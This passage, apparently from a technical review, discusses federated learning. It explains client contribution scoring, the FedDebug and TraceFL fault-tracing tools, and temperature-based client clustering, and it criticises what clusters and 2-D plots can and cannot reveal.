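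*Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) tested such shortcuts with nine clients on four image datasets, three of them medical. It compared each method's ranking of the clients with the ranking from full retraining, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The round-by-round Shapley value scored at least 0.97, while leave-one-out scored between 0.48 and 0.75.

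They also compared the round-by-round Shapley ranking with a ranking by cosine similarity to the global model. The correlation was between 0.00 and 0.21, so similarity was a poor predictor of contribution. However, their formula compares whole models, which may all look alike because they share a starting point. Comparing only the updates might have worked better.

### Contributions of whole clusters

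Treating each cluster as a single player means the calculation takes much less computation. With 100 clients in five clusters, there are only 31 combinations to evaluate. In the example with three hospitals, the cluster of A and B adds 60 if it comes first and 90 − 42 = 48 if it comes after C. Its value is the average of the two, 54, and C's value is 36.

*Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) estimates cluster values in this way from a sample of random orders. Its claim that a cluster will get a value near zero if other clusters already provide its information is true only in orders where those other clusters come first. Two identical clusters each come first half the time, so they should share the credit equally.

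Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that the server needs to evaluate these combinations. But each client knows its own update and can subtract it from the total, so Jaramillo Velez and colleagues have clients calculate the scores on a test set that the server shares. One score is the average of the client's leave-one-out result and the gain it produces alone, rescaled so that all the clients' scores add up to the total gain. For A, B and C this gives 28.1, 28.1 and 33.8, very close to their Shapley values. In the test against full retraining, the correlation was between 0.83 and 0.98.

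A selfish client could exaggerate its own result, so Jaramillo Velez and colleagues also propose a score that relies only on measurements by the other clients. This score ranked clients about as well as the original one, but it can reward a client that contributes nothing. In one example with three clients, such a client gets a quarter of the total credit.

All of these scores depend on choices that have little to do with the clients. *FedRandom* (2026) notes that the scores vary with the rule for combining updates, and that no rule has a clear argument in its favor over the others. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) adds that they vary with the objective and can be manipulated with poisoned data. A hospital with data on a rare disease might score close to zero on a test set of common cases but high on a test set of the rare disease.

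### FedDebug

Engineers looking for a fault usually want to know which client caused it. *FedDebug* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) adapts ordinary software debugging to this problem. It records the clients' models and reported metrics in every round. When something goes wrong, a developer can step back through the rounds in a simulation while the real training continues. After finding a faulty client, the developer can remove it and retrain from the round where the fault began.

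To find the faulty client, the server needs each client's model but no real data or labels:

1. It generates random images and selects up to ten of them. For each selected image, at least five clients must predict the same class, and they must be a different set of clients each time.
2. It runs every client's model on an image and records which neurons are active.
3. It leaves out each client in turn and counts the neurons that are active in all the remaining models.
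4. It names the client whose absence leaves the most neurons in common.

If $A_i$ is the set of neurons active in client $i$'s model, the suspect is

$$\arg\max_k \left| \bigcap_{i \neq k} A_i \right|$$

Suppose four clients activate the neurons {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 3, 5}, {1, 2, 3, 6} and {1, 5, 6}. The first three clients share neurons 1, 2 and 3, but any group of three that includes the last client shares only neuron 1, so the tool singles out the last client.

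This procedure always flags a client, even if every client is healthy, so the developer needs a reason to suspect a client before running it. It also assumes that normal clients behave alike.

FedDebug correctly identified a single faulty client among 10, 30 or 50 every time in 36 settings. When there were two to seven faulty clients, it removed each suspect and searched again, with an average accuracy of 90.3%. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 80% for the ResNet-50 network with 50 clients. Finding one faulty client took about 2.1% of a round's training time, and recording the data added about 1.2%.

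The faults were severe because the faulty clients had wrong labels on all their training data. When only 40% of the labels were wrong, accuracy was about 58% with one network and 87.5% with another. In the "non-IID" tests, clients had different amounts of data but a random mix of classes, so these tests don't show how FedDebug would treat an honest hospital with unusual patients.

### TraceFL

FedDebug looks for a bad client, while *TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) describes a tool for developers who want to know which client is behind a particular answer. The tool works because each weight in the global model is an average of the clients' weights, so the server can divide the input to any neuron exactly among the clients.

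The server runs the global model on the example in question. For each neuron $j$, it calculates how strongly the output $y$ responds to a small change in the neuron's activation $a_j$. It then gives client $k$ the score

$$T_k = \sum_j \beta_j\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}\; p_k \,(w_{k,j} \cdot z_j)$$

where $p_k$ is the client's share of the training examples, $w_{k,j}$ are its weights for the neuron and $z_j$ are the neuron's inputs in the global model. The factor $\beta_j$ gives later layers more influence. Finally, the server rescales the scores so that they add up to one.

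A high score doesn't mean that the answer would change without that client. Suppose a single weight was 4 before the round, and two clients with equal amounts of data return 4 and 6, so the new weight is 5. If the input, the gradient and $\beta$ are all 1, the clients' scores before rescaling are 2 and 3. The first client gets a substantial score although it returned the weight unchanged. Removing it would raise the new weight to 6, and removing the second would lower it to 4.

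TraceFL also scores only the clients in the latest round. If the model learned to recognise a disease from a hospital that took part 20 rounds ago, TraceFL credits the clients in the latest round instead.

Across six image and text datasets and four kinds of network, TraceFL identified a responsible client for 99.1% of correct predictions. The researchers counted a client as responsible if its data included the predicted class. This is a fairly weak test, because if six of the ten clients in a round have that class, a random guess is right 60% of the time. They didn't check whether the prediction changed when the client was left out.

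In a harder test, ten clients had uneven mixtures of classes, and one had mislabelled a single class. TraceFL found the faulty client 99.3% of the time across image and text data, while FedDebug found it only 32% of the time on the images, despite its perfect record with completely mislabelled data. TraceFL took an average of 3.7 seconds, compared with 1.1 for FedDebug. TraceFL also needs access to each client's model, and Gill and colleagues designed it for classification, so it may not work for a model that generates text.

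### Detecting when clients diverge

Zuziak, Pellungrini and Rinzivillo's one-shot method tracks a single number, which they call the temperature. In each round, the server calculates the cosine distance $\gamma_{ij}$ between every pair of the $n$ clients' updates. The temperature in their experiments is

$$T = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \gamma_{ij}^2}$$

The temperature is 0 if all updates point the same way. The server divides the clients into clusters the first time the temperature rises from one round to the next. If it goes from 0.30 to 0.22 and then 0.25, the server divides them in the third round.

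The earlier example with 15 majority and 5 minority clients shows why this can work. The temperature is 0 until the parameter falls below 4, where the two groups' updates start to point in opposite directions and the temperature jumps to 0.63. However, the temperature could also rise without any conflict, because updates point in mostly random directions once a model suits everyone. It doesn't depend on the length of the updates, so it can't distinguish the two cases the way Sattler's splitting method does.

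In *One-Shot Clustering for Federated Learning*, Zuziak, Pellungrini and Rinzivillo (2024) expected the temperature to rise at first and then fall, but in the 2025 version they expected it either to fall and then rise or to rise from the start.

The 2025 study covered 40 scenarios with three true groups of clients, and the method split the clients between rounds 2 and 9. At the split, every pair of clients from different groups was further apart than any pair from the same group in 25 scenarios. These included all 16 scenarios with handwritten digits or clothing, but none of the eight with CIFAR-10. In those eight, the closest clients from different groups had a cosine distance of less than 0.002, so the groups were hard to separate.

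The temperature therefore seems to be a useful signal of when clients diverge, at least when their classes differ, but it doesn't show why they diverge.

### Different clusters, different explanations

After the split, each client gets its cluster's model, so explaining the client's predictions explains that model instead of the shared one. Zuziak and colleagues found that Grad-CAM highlights were more focused with better clusters, but these highlights also explain the cluster models. They used images from the same cluster, other clusters and a balanced test set on the server, with samples of 350 images for most datasets.

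The best cluster models were also much more accurate than the shared model. On CIFAR-10, they had an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall) of 0.65 on clients' own data, compared with 0.24 for the shared model. This comparison can show that a client may get a better explanation from a model trained for similar clients, but it can't explain why the shared model made its mistakes, because the cluster models have different parameters.

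The highlights are also incomplete explanations, because they show which parts of an image a model used as evidence but not how it used them. In some cases, two models had almost identical highlights for the same image but predicted different classes.

### What a flat plot can hide

Engineers often look at clusters on a two-dimensional plot, but updates have far more than two dimensions. Even four clients can be too many to plot accurately. If their updates are equally long and at right angles to one another, every pair is the same distance apart, which no flat plot can show. Placing the clients at the corners of a square puts diagonal pairs 41% further apart than neighbours. Other layouts may suggest clusters that don't exist.

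A plot can also hide an important difference. Suppose six clients send these updates to a model with three parameters:

| Client | Update |
|---|---|
| A | (10, 0, 0) |
| B | (−10, 0, 0) |
| C | (0, 5, 0) |
| D | (0, −5, 0) |
| E | (0, 0, 0) |
| F | (0, 0, 3) |

Here, principal component analysis keeps the first two parameters, which vary most. It preserves 97% of the variation but puts E and F on the same point. If the third parameter controls a backdoor, the plot hides the only client that changed it. An engineer should therefore check any apparent cluster against the original distances.

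### Why intent and mechanism stay hidden

Even accurate distances don't show why a client sent its update, since an accident and an attack can produce the same distances. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the updates, such as a hospital's access logs.

Similarity between clients also doesn't show how the model works internally. Suppose four hospitals form a cluster, and the shared model wrongly finds pneumonia in many of their X-rays. The hospitals use the same type of scanner, which produces darker images with a small mark in the corner, and they treat older patients. The model might be relying on the mark, the darkness or signs of age, and the cluster is consistent with all three.

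An engineer could test the first explanation by erasing the mark from an X-ray and checking whether the diagnosis changes. Comparing the models' behaviour, as Federated Behavioural Planes does with counterfactuals, is closer to this test than comparing their parameters. But a changed diagnosis would show only that the mark matters. To find the neurons that respond to it, the engineer would also have to change their activations.

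### Clusters as a place to start looking

Defenders of clustering can reply that a cluster is useful if it helps engineers decide where to look, even if it explains nothing by itself. Bogacka and colleagues, for example, traced a spike in the loss to one group of clients, which helped them find the actual cause, exploding gradients.

This is a reasonable defence, but any way of dividing up the clients can narrow a search. Suppose one of 64 clients is faulty, and an engineer can retrain the model without some of them to see whether the fault disappears. The engineer can find the faulty client in six runs by removing a random half, then half of the clients that could still be faulty, and so on. Clusters offer no obvious advantage here.

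Clusters could help much more when several similar clients share a fault. If eight of the 64 clients have the same broken scanner, a random half will usually contain some of them but not all, so the fault may persist whichever half the engineer removes. If those eight form one of eight equal clusters, the engineer can find them in three runs by removing half of the suspected clusters each time.

An experiment could test whether this advantage is real. Researchers would plant known faults in many training runs, such as a broken scanner at several hospitals, one mislabelled class, or a learning rate that is too high for every client. Some runs would also include honest hospitals whose patients have rare diseases. Teams of investigators who didn't know the cause would receive either the real clusters, random groups of the same sizes, or a ranking of individual clients from a tool such as TraceFL.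 The researchers would count how many retraining runs each team needed to find the cause, and how often it blamed an honest client.

If the real clusters were no better than the random groups, the defenders' argument would fail. The runs with a bad learning rate would be especially informative because no client is at fault in them, but an investigator who trusts the clusters too much will still blame one.
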